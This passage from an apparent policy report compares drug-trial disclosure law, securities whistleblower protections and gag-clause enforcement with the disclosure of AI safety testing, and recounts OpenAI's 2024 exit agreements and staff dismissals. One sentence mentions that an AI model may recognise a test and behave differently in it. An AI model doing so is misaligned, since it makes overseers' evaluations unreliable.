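Employees played a larger part in a later case against GlaxoSmithKline. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to promoting paroxetine for patients under 18 and to failing to give the FDA safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia. It paid $3 billion in total. Former employees had brought some of the civil claims under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. They could sue because public health programmes had paid for the drugs. An employee of an AI company would need a similar link to government money to use the Act.

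The FDA also knew more than doctors could read about Merck's painkiller Vioxx. In November 2000, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial of about 8,000 patients that reported 17 heart attacks among those on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck had already told the FDA about three more in the Vioxx group. When the journal's editors criticised the omission in 2005, the authors replied that the three had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis. Merck had also argued that Vioxx looked worse than it was because naproxen protected the heart. The company withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

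Two months later David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that the agency could not protect the country against another Vioxx. He also said that his superiors had pressed for softer conclusions. The Whistleblower Protection Act covered Graham but not drug company employees.

### Two versions of the same evidence

Turner and colleagues measured how much the published results of antidepressant trials differed from the evidence in the FDA's files. They obtained the agency's reviews of trials for 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004, partly through Freedom of Information requests and partly from its website. The reviews covered 74 registered studies with 12,564 adult patients. The researchers searched for a journal article on each study and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none. They then compared the result that each article presented as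 the main one with the FDA's verdict on the trial.

| FDA's verdict | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 studies) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable (12 studies) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24 studies) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found positive results in 48 of 51 published studies (94%). In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 studies were positive (51%). The 11 studies in the middle column had all failed on the main outcome named in their protocols. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave more prominence to a better result.

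Selective publication also made the drugs look more effective. The average effect size, the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data. The published figure was 32% higher overall and 11% to 69% higher for individual drugs.

These numbers do not prove that companies hid the failures, because Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit articles, journals had rejected them, or both. The comparison was possible only because the FDA held a complete list of the trials and their planned outcomes, which the companies could not revise afterwards.

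### The 2007 duty to publish

Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made public disclosure a legal duty. For each trial the law covers, a "responsible party", usually the company or institution that initiated the trial, must register the study on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must then post summary results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the main outcome. These results include side effects and the outcomes named at registration.

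The Act covers only part of medical research. It excludes phase 1 trials, which are the earliest drug trials, and observational studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Companies can also obtain a delay in posting results for a product that the FDA has not yet approved. It was unclear for a decade which trials the Act covered, until a detailed federal rule took effect in January 2017. That rule also extended the duty to post results to products that never reach the market, so a company could no longer keep a failed drug's trial results secret by abandoning the drug.

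The FDA enforces trial reporting rules in stages, starting with a preliminary warning called a pre-notice. If the problem continues, the agency can issue a public notice of noncompliance. A responsible party that still does nothing for 30 days faces fines of up to $10,000 a day, an amount that rises with inflation. The government can also withhold research grants.

### Compliance without fines

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) made the first thorough check of compliance with the 2017 rule in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019, leaving out doubtful cases. Of these trials, 40.9% had results posted on time and 63.8% had results posted at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors. Trials sponsored by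 the US government did worst, with 31.4% on time.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no public record of any enforcement action under the rule. They also found that commercial secrecy sometimes keeps outsiders from knowing whether the law covers a trial, because the registry does not show whether certain trials belong to an application for approval.

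European findings were similar. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,274 trials that were due to report under European Commission rules and found results for about half. By November 2026 the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, had begun to enforce disclosure, according to *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (GMJ News, 2026).

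The FDA has become somewhat more active. In 2024 it refused a petition for fines from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, citing its discretion, but it started publishing its pre-notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the website. An independent tracker's figure is 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. Both figures are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, although the FDA's count may not cover the same kinds of trial.

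Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who write for the industry, accept in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026) that this may happen in a few cases, but they mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Government and university trials also have a poor reporting record, which supports this explanation to some extent because their sponsors seldom have a share price to protect. The missing evidence does patients the same harm whether it was suppressed or left unreported by mistake.

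Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA sent further noncompliance letters to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). TranspariMED, a campaign group that had proposed the mass reminders, reported that the agency had never imposed a fine. The group blames the wording of the law, which forces FDA staff to study each trial's files before they can say whether the duty applies.

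The legal duty to post trial results seems to have some effect even though it is weakly enforced. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 811 completed trials of one class of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered (89%), but for only 177 of the other 687 (26%). The covered trials probably differ in other ways, such as size and funding, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

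### Trial reports in Europe and rejection letters in the United States

A registry summary leaves out most of what a company knows, while the full clinical study report can run to thousands of pages. European authorities have done more than American ones to make these reports public. In 2007 two researchers asked the European Medicines Agency for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency refused, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, rejected that justification in 2010, and the agency released the documents.

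Under a policy in force since 2015, the agency publishes clinical reports without waiting for a request, including those for drugs it rejects. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides. It suspended most of this work from 2018 to 2023, largely because of its move from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote.

Two manufacturers went to court to stop the agency from releasing reports on request. PTC Therapeutics wanted to protect a trial report on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD Animal Health wanted to protect toxicology studies of a veterinary medicine. Both argued that such reports are confidential as a whole. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the reports should generally be presumed confidential, but in January 2020 the court ruled against the companies, holding that the agency did not have to presume this. A company that objects must identify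 the passages it wants withheld and explain how releasing them would cause specific and reasonably foreseeable harm to its commercial interests.

Seven months earlier, the US Supreme Court had moved in the opposite direction by dropping the competitive-harm test in *Argus Leader*. A company whose safety report is in a government file therefore has a stronger claim to secrecy in the US than in the EU.

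The FDA has become more open about why it declines to approve drugs. When it turns down a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. The agency long treated these letters as confidential, so the public depended on the company's own account. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the companies had left out most of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs that it had later approved. That September it added 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to release new ones promptly. It still redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Congress had not changed the secrecy laws, which suggests that withholding the letters had been at least partly the agency's choice.

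### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug law requires companies to disclose but does little directly for their employees. Congress gave food workers federal protection against retaliation in 2011 but has not added similar protection for drug company employees to the drug statute. The duty to disclose still helps these employees indirectly, because a company that withholds a required safety report breaks the law. An employee who takes the missing data to the FDA in confidence is therefore reporting a suspected violation, as the trade secret immunity requires. The tester in version A has no such violation to report. A similar duty for AI developers would create one, even if the regulator never fined anybody.

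The comparison is weaker on measurement. A drug trial has a main outcome, fixed in advance, and a statistical test of whether the drug achieved it. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, which is partly why Anthropic's chemistry experts could disagree so widely about Mythos 5.1. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a drug cannot do. Nobody could repeat the antidepressant study with AI system cards, because no public authority holds a full list of the tests that developers planned and ran.

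Some of this difference could shrink. Drug trials did not always have firm standards, and regulators wrote many of them after 1962. Before running its main tests, a developer could register them and the score it would treat as dangerous, without waiting for the industry to agree on a method. A rule that covered every test would be harder to justify, because testers find many dangerous behaviours by improvising, and a developer that had to publish each attempt might allow fewer of them. The drug law's exemption for phase 1 trials is a precedent for regulating exploratory work more lightly.

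Publishing evidence of dangerous AI capabilities also carries a risk that drug regulators rarely face. Doctors need to know that a pill causes heart attacks, and that information is almost no help to someone who wants to hurt others. The prompts and transcripts behind a finding about biological weapons could help such a person a great deal. This risk is a good reason to send the technical evidence to a qualified agency and publish only the conclusion, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. Paroxetine shows what can happen when a regulator knows about a problem and the people relying on the drug do not.

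The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds its trial data, a power that US authorities mostly lack over AI. A company that fails to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov faces only a fine, which the agency has never imposed. California and New York have started to require some AI developers to publish safety reports, but neither state requires a regulator's approval before release, so their rules more closely resemble the duty to post trial results. The one-year deadline for posting results would also suit AI badly, because a developer may have replaced the model by then. The 15-day rule for reporting serious side effects is a better fit, since it requires a report before anyone has settled what caused the harm.

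## Securities law after Enron: protected tips and banned gag clauses, 2002 to 2024

Congress has twice passed laws protecting people who report securities violations, though it has never added protection for drug company employees to the drug statute. The first law followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, and the second the financial crisis of 2008. Because both laws exist to protect investors, an employee who finds that an AI model is dangerous can use them only if the finding bears on something the developer told investors or should have told them.

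### What companies must tell investors

A company with publicly traded shares must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Most private companies do not have to, but the main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to any purchase or sale of shares, including in a private funding round. In 2018 the SEC brought fraud charges against Theranos, a private company that had raised more than $700 million while exaggerating what its blood-testing machine could do.

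Rule 10b-5 covers only material facts. The Supreme Court set the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had to tell shareholders before a vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* find the fact important. The Supreme Court thought this too strict on companies, which would protect themselves by giving shareholders too much trivial information.

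Capability findings usually concern something that may never happen, such as a terrorist using the model. The Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had falsely denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, and shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher merger price. The Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can still be material if it would be large enough.

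This reasoning suits catastrophic risks, but magnitude here means the effect on the company and its investors. A biological attack would count because of the lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation that followed, not because of the deaths. A more ordinary consequence, such as a delayed release, might matter just as much to an investor. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, a company can't call a danger a trade secret merely because customers would leave if they knew about it, but under securities law, the prospect of losing them makes the danger material to investors.

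A company can lawfully keep even a material fact secret. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. Macquarie's share price fell 41% in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that a separate SEC regulation required Macquarie to disclose known trends that could affect its revenue.

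The Court unanimously held that an investor bringing a private claim under this part of the rule must identify a statement that the omission made misleading, and that breaking a disclosure duty is not enough. The Court distinguished a half-truth, which leaves out critical qualifying information, from a pure omission, where the company says nothing. The SEC can still punish a company that leaves required information out of its filings. Another statute makes companies liable for omitting required facts from a registration statement, the document they file before selling shares to the public. A developer preparing a public offering therefore has less freedom to keep quiet.

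In version A of the invented case, then, a private developer that says nothing about biological risk has probably not deceived its investors. It would face greater legal risk if it had told them its testing found no serious dangers.

Version B looks like a half-truth, because the developer calls the risk low and omits two results that contradict the claim. The developer could argue that it wrote the safety report for the public, not investors, but courts have applied Rule 10b-5 to public statements that investors would be expected to rely on. It could also argue that "low risk" was an honest opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. An opinion based on tests the developer knows to be worthless fits that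 description well. The tester in version B therefore has a plausible securities violation to report.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the employees of listed companies

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Within days, a lawyer at Enron's outside law firm emailed the company advice on the risks of dismissing employees who made such reports, and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron went bankrupt that December. The lawyer's email helped persuade Congress to include section 806, an anti-retaliation provision, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

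The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that receives complaints, gives the text of the section in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. A listed company, its consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors may not dismiss, demote, threaten or harass an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank, securities or shareholder fraud, or a violation of SEC rules. The employee is protected even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The employee may report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or other person at the company with authority to investigate misconduct.

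The protection for reports to a supervisor is valuable because most employees raise a concern at work first. An employee has only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, and may take the case to a federal jury if the department has not decided it within another 180 days. An employee who wins can get the job back, lost pay with interest, and legal costs. Employers cannot make employees waive these rights or take such disputes to private arbitration.

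The Act reaches some people outside listed companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), two employees of private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds said their employers had retaliated against them for reporting suspected fraud. The funds were public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that section 806 protects the employees of a public company's private contractors. It pointed out that Enron's outside accountants and lawyers had also been able to see the fraud. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the ruling could extend a law about corporate fraud to the babysitter of a public company's employee.

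By this logic, a tester at an outside evaluator working for Google or Meta could have a claim if the tester's report concerned fraud by the listed company. Employees of a private developer, however large, would generally have no claim over their own employer's conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic grew into major companies while private, so most of the industry's best-known whistleblowing disputes fell outside the Act.

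Section 806 does not protect disclosures to the press. Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reports. In April 2007, a *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* reporter asked them about Boeing's compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Both gave the reporter company information, and Boeing fired them. They argued that telling a journalist "caused" information to reach a protected recipient, because Congress or a regulator might eventually read the newspaper.

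The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in 2011 in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, because the statute lists who can receive protected reports and the media are not on the list. Courthouse News reported that the judges called the auditors' version a "boundless interpretation of the statute". The ruling is hard to fault as a reading of the text, but it means that the Act does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist after reports to a supervisor and an agency have produced no action.

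Employees who choose a permitted recipient have a fairly light burden of proof. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant reports that he had to certify as his own independent views. UBS fired him, citing cutbacks. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to prove such intent. An employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

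This matters in a growing AI company, where teams reorganise constantly and an employer can easily find another explanation for a dismissal. But litigation can be slow even under a favourable standard. In 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed Murray, the appeals court ordered a new trial because of an error in the jury instructions.

### Dodd-Frank and paid tips to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a financial reward for whistleblowers who voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC must pay them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If it collected $10 million from a developer that had misled investors about safety tests, the employee who reported it would receive between $1 million and $3 million. The SEC starts from 30% if it expects the award to be $5 million or less and finds nothing that counts against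 the claimant.

Awards depend on how much money is actually collected, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who substantially advanced an investigation but received nothing because the agency had not collected any money. The SEC reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblowers had waited too long to report, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An AI employee who kept quiet until valuable shares had vested could have an award reduced on both grounds.

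A whistleblower can file anonymously, but only through an attorney, whose name goes to the SEC with the tip. The SEC must learn the whistleblower's identity before paying an award. It must protect that identity, but according to the legal reference site FindLaw, it may have to reveal it to a defendant in a public case and may share it with prosecutors, other regulators and foreign authorities. Anonymity is also weaker when only a few people ran a test, because the developer can guess who reported it from the SEC's first question.

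Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation gives employees more protection than the older one. It applies to any "employer", listed or private. An employee can sue in federal court without first going to the Labor Department, usually has at least three years to sue, and can recover double back pay. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Whistleblower status, award eligibility, confidentiality, and retaliation protections*, the SEC can also enforce the ban, and an employee does not have to qualify for an award to be protected.

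The Dodd-Frank Act protects only whistleblowers who have gone to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, was fired after he told senior management about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC and had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission". The SEC had tried to extend the protection to internal reports, but the Court held that the definition did not allow this.

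After the decision, an employee who reports internally first can be fired before Dodd-Frank's protection applies, even though the SEC may increase a whistleblower's award for using the company's internal reporting system. Sarbanes-Oxley protects such employees at listed companies. At a private developer, a tester who reports a misleading investor statement to a manager has neither law's protection until a report reaches the SEC, and SEC rules now require that report to be in writing.

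### The rule against gag clauses

Anti-retaliation statutes help employees who have already spoken, but a confidentiality agreement can keep them from speaking at all. In 2011 the SEC used its powers under Dodd-Frank to adopt Rule 21F-17, which forbids "any action to impede" anyone from contacting its staff about a possible securities law violation. The rule's text (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) expressly covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, except for certain agreements that protect communications between lawyers and clients. If an employee contacts SEC staff, the rule also lets the staff speak to that employee without the permission of the company's lawyers.

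KBR, an engineering company in Houston, was the first company the SEC (2015) charged under the rule for restrictive contract language. KBR made witnesses in some internal investigations sign statements warning that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had stopped someone from contacting the agency, but the company still paid $130,000 and added wording that employees could report possible violations to federal agencies without permission. The SEC did not need a silenced employee to come forward, which matters because employees silenced by an agreement are unlikely to do so.

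Later cases concerned less obvious restrictions. Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company with 236 employees, allowed departing staff to contact government agencies but required some of them to waive any whistleblower award. It paid a $225,000 penalty, and the SEC (2023) warned that the rule applies to private companies as well as public ones. The case matters for AI because many developers have been private. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements on similar grounds.

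The largest penalty for restrictive agreements alone was the $18 million J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay over agreements with its clients. The firm had asked clients who received more than $1,000 from it in a settlement or credit to keep the underlying facts secret. Clients could answer questions from the SEC but could not contact the agency first, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). Permission to answer is of little use, because regulators seldom know what to ask about a problem that nobody has reported. PLANADVISER, a trade publication, reported that 362 clients had signed, with settlements of up to $165,000. Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action* (2024) noted that this was the first such case over a firm's standard settlements with retail investors.

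That September, seven more companies agreed to pay a total of over $3 million, partly for making employees waive whistleblower awards, the National Law Review reported. In January 2025 the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million over restrictive separation agreements and a failure to fix known weaknesses in its investment models (National Law Review). The agreements had required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Employees who had filed one could not honestly sign, and refusing would have exposed them. Two Sigma also had a legal duty to the clients whose money it invested using the models. Without a comparable duty, an AI developer's failure to fix a known weakness in a model is not automatically a violation that an employee can report.

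Some companies' lawyers criticise the rule. Bishop calls it "outrageously broad" in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, because "any action" could cover conduct that has nothing to do with whistleblowing. The SEC's authority is also open to question, because Dodd-Frank does not mention confidentiality agreements and the SEC relied on its general power to make rules for the whistleblower programme. A federal court in New York accepted this in 2020, but a 2024 Supreme Court decision reduced the deference courts owe agencies. Most companies have preferred to pay a modest sum rather than challenge the SEC's authority in court. The objection is strongest against the award-waiver cases, where employees remained free to talk. The SEC answers that Congress meant the money as an incentive, and that taking it away discourages reports.

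Rule 21F-17 also covers only communication with the SEC about securities violations. Tyler Shultz, a Theranos employee, reported the company's faulty testing practices to a New York health regulator and later spoke to a journalist. Theranos's lawyers accused him of revealing trade secrets, and his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on his defence. The rule would not have covered either disclosure. Nor would it cover an AI tester who warns a public health or national security agency about a biological weapons risk.

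### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year and denied awards to 275. It then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but made 65 awards worth more than $158 million over the full fiscal year. Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thinks the agency has become more "stingy" but sees strong support for the programme inside it (*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

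The number of cases is a greater concern for future whistleblowers, since awards depend on successful enforcement. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* found that the SEC brought 22% fewer actions in its first full fiscal year under Chairman Paul Atkins than in the year before. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the totals at 348 actions and about $1.1 billion. The agency's leaders say these counts do not measure success. They might be right about deterrence, but a whistleblower whose tip leads to no action receives no award.

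The SEC has continued to enforce Rule 21F-17 after its change of leadership. On 22 May 2026 it settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, where about 148 departing employees had waived their right to whistleblower awards in return for severance pay. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) described the settlement as the first action under the rule since Atkins took over. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc.* (2026) acknowledges that the company had begun removing the clause before the agency contacted it, and that the SEC knew of nobody the clause had deterred. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or roughly $1,000 per agreement. A fine of that size would be trivial for a frontier developer. The order mainly affects the lawyers who draft such agreements, because it shows that the clause is illegal even if the company never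 enforces it.

### Bank examiners and confidential supervision

Banking regulators can look for problems without waiting for tips, because federal law lets their examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. They examine most banks every 12 to 18 months. At the largest banks, teams of resident examiners work year-round, reading internal reports and meeting managers. Regulators rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) on matters such as its capital, management and ability to meet withdrawals, and they can order a bank to correct any problems they find. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it admits to its offices with resident bank examiners.

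Banks publish detailed quarterly accounts, and regulators publish their formal enforcement orders, but examination reports and ratings are confidential. They belong to the regulator, and a bank generally may not publish its own rating. Defenders of this secrecy argue that bankers are more candid with examiners who will not expose them, and that news of a poor rating could start a run and destroy a bank that might otherwise recover.

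Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 shows that giving a regulator complete access does not guarantee a good outcome if the regulator is slow. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had found many of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time. Because the warnings were confidential, depositors learned of them only after the failure, and nobody outside could press the bank or its examiners to act.

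The argument about bank runs gives little support for hiding the conclusions of AI safety tests, because public alarm can make a weak bank fail but doesn't make a model any better at designing weapons.

Bank employees also have a protection that would help the tester in version A. Under 12 U.S.C. 1831j, which dates from 1989, an insured bank may not retaliate against an employee who reports a possible violation of any law to a federal banking agency or the Attorney General. The statute also covers reports of gross mismanagement and, like New York's whistleblower law, of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

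### What AI employees would need

No federal agency has general authority to examine frontier models the way banking regulators examine banks. The SEC can accept a tip about an AI developer and demand the company's documents, but SEC staff would investigate whether the company misled investors. If they found that it had, they could seek penalties and corrected statements. They could not decide whether the model was too dangerous to release, and a developer that accurately described the danger to investors could satisfy securities law and still release the model.

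A reward programme would be difficult to copy without such an agency. The SEC pays awards from a fund of penalties from companies that broke securities law, so an AI version would need either enforceable duties backed by substantial fines or an appropriation from Congress. The awards would have to be large to influence engineers whose shares may be worth millions. Rewards also attract bad tips. An AI agency could receive thousands of vague warnings about machine consciousness or imminent doom, and would need technical staff to find the few that contained a real test result.

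A version of Rule 21F-17 would be much easier to adopt. A legislature could forbid AI developers from impeding reports to a named agency about serious dangers without first deciding how to measure capabilities, what companies must publish or who may release a model. The agency could act on a contract as soon as it saw the wording, without waiting for an employee to risk dismissal or a lawsuit by challenging it. By comparison, the trade secret immunity of 2016 only limits what an employer can recover if its contract omits the required notice. A ban on gag clauses would still need an agency willing to read the contracts, and employees who reported would need separate protection against dismissal.

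## OpenAI's exit agreements and the law of nondisclosure contracts, 2024

OpenAI's terms for departing employees were not public for years, partly because employees who accepted them also agreed to keep them secret. The terms became public in May 2024, after a researcher refused to sign. OpenAI withdrew them under pressure from the press and its own staff, and no court appears to have ruled on them. How far a contract can stop an employee from disclosing a dangerous test result therefore still depends on general contract law, which is unsettled on this point.

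### What OpenAI asked departing employees to sign

OpenAI paid its employees largely in equity that vested, or became theirs, on a fixed schedule. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported in Vox on 17 May that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

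Five days later, a second Vox article published the documents behind the threat. Under the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, former employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained the NDA and the non-disparagement clause. Employees who had accepted equity years earlier therefore learned only on leaving that they had to agree to both permanently to keep it.

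OpenAI gave at least two people seven days to sign their exit agreements and resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee hired a lawyer and declined the first agreement. The company then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares for cash. Shares he could not sell would be worth little to him, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had not taken any back.

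*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreement. It quoted a clause making them liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke their promises. According to the post, the agreement forbade almost anything that might hurt OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this interpretation was too broad and argued that part of the wording was meant only to stop people from poaching business relationships.

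Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, believing he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. His refusal preserved his right to criticise OpenAI but did not free him to reveal what he had seen there, because the confidentiality agreement from when he was hired still bound him.

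### The reversal

OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the clawback provision and wrote that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that Altman had signed the incorporation papers containing the clawback terms in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon had signed a letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign or lose the equity. A signature does not prove that an executive read every clause, but this clause was unusual enough that a California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious".

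On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them.

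Comments on the LessWrong post show that not all of the emails granted the release that had been announced. Some released the recipient from the non-disparagement clause, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One recipient doubted that an email had any legal effect, since the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties. Another asked the company for permission before mentioning the release, because the promise to keep the agreement secret still seemed to be in force.

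### Two accounts of a dismissal

Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety staff, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave in June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were far too weak. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. Months later the company fired him over a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028,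 which he said reflected a timetable OpenAI had already published. He also said the company told him that, without the security memo, it would have warned him instead of firing him.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. The same report confirms that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that executives told neither the public nor the FBI. The breach makes his worry about security look reasonable, but it doesn't settle why he lost his job.

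Even on his own account, Aschenbrenner would have had a difficult legal case. He had told the board about a danger rather than a crime, and California's general whistleblower statute protects only reports of suspected violations of law. The shared document gave OpenAI a separate ground for dismissal, and a court would have had to decide which reason was the real one. Similar disputes have followed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and gave an unrelated reason that she denies. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three more dismissed workers blamed their outspokenness about safety, while the company blamed mishandled information.

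### The demand for a right to warn

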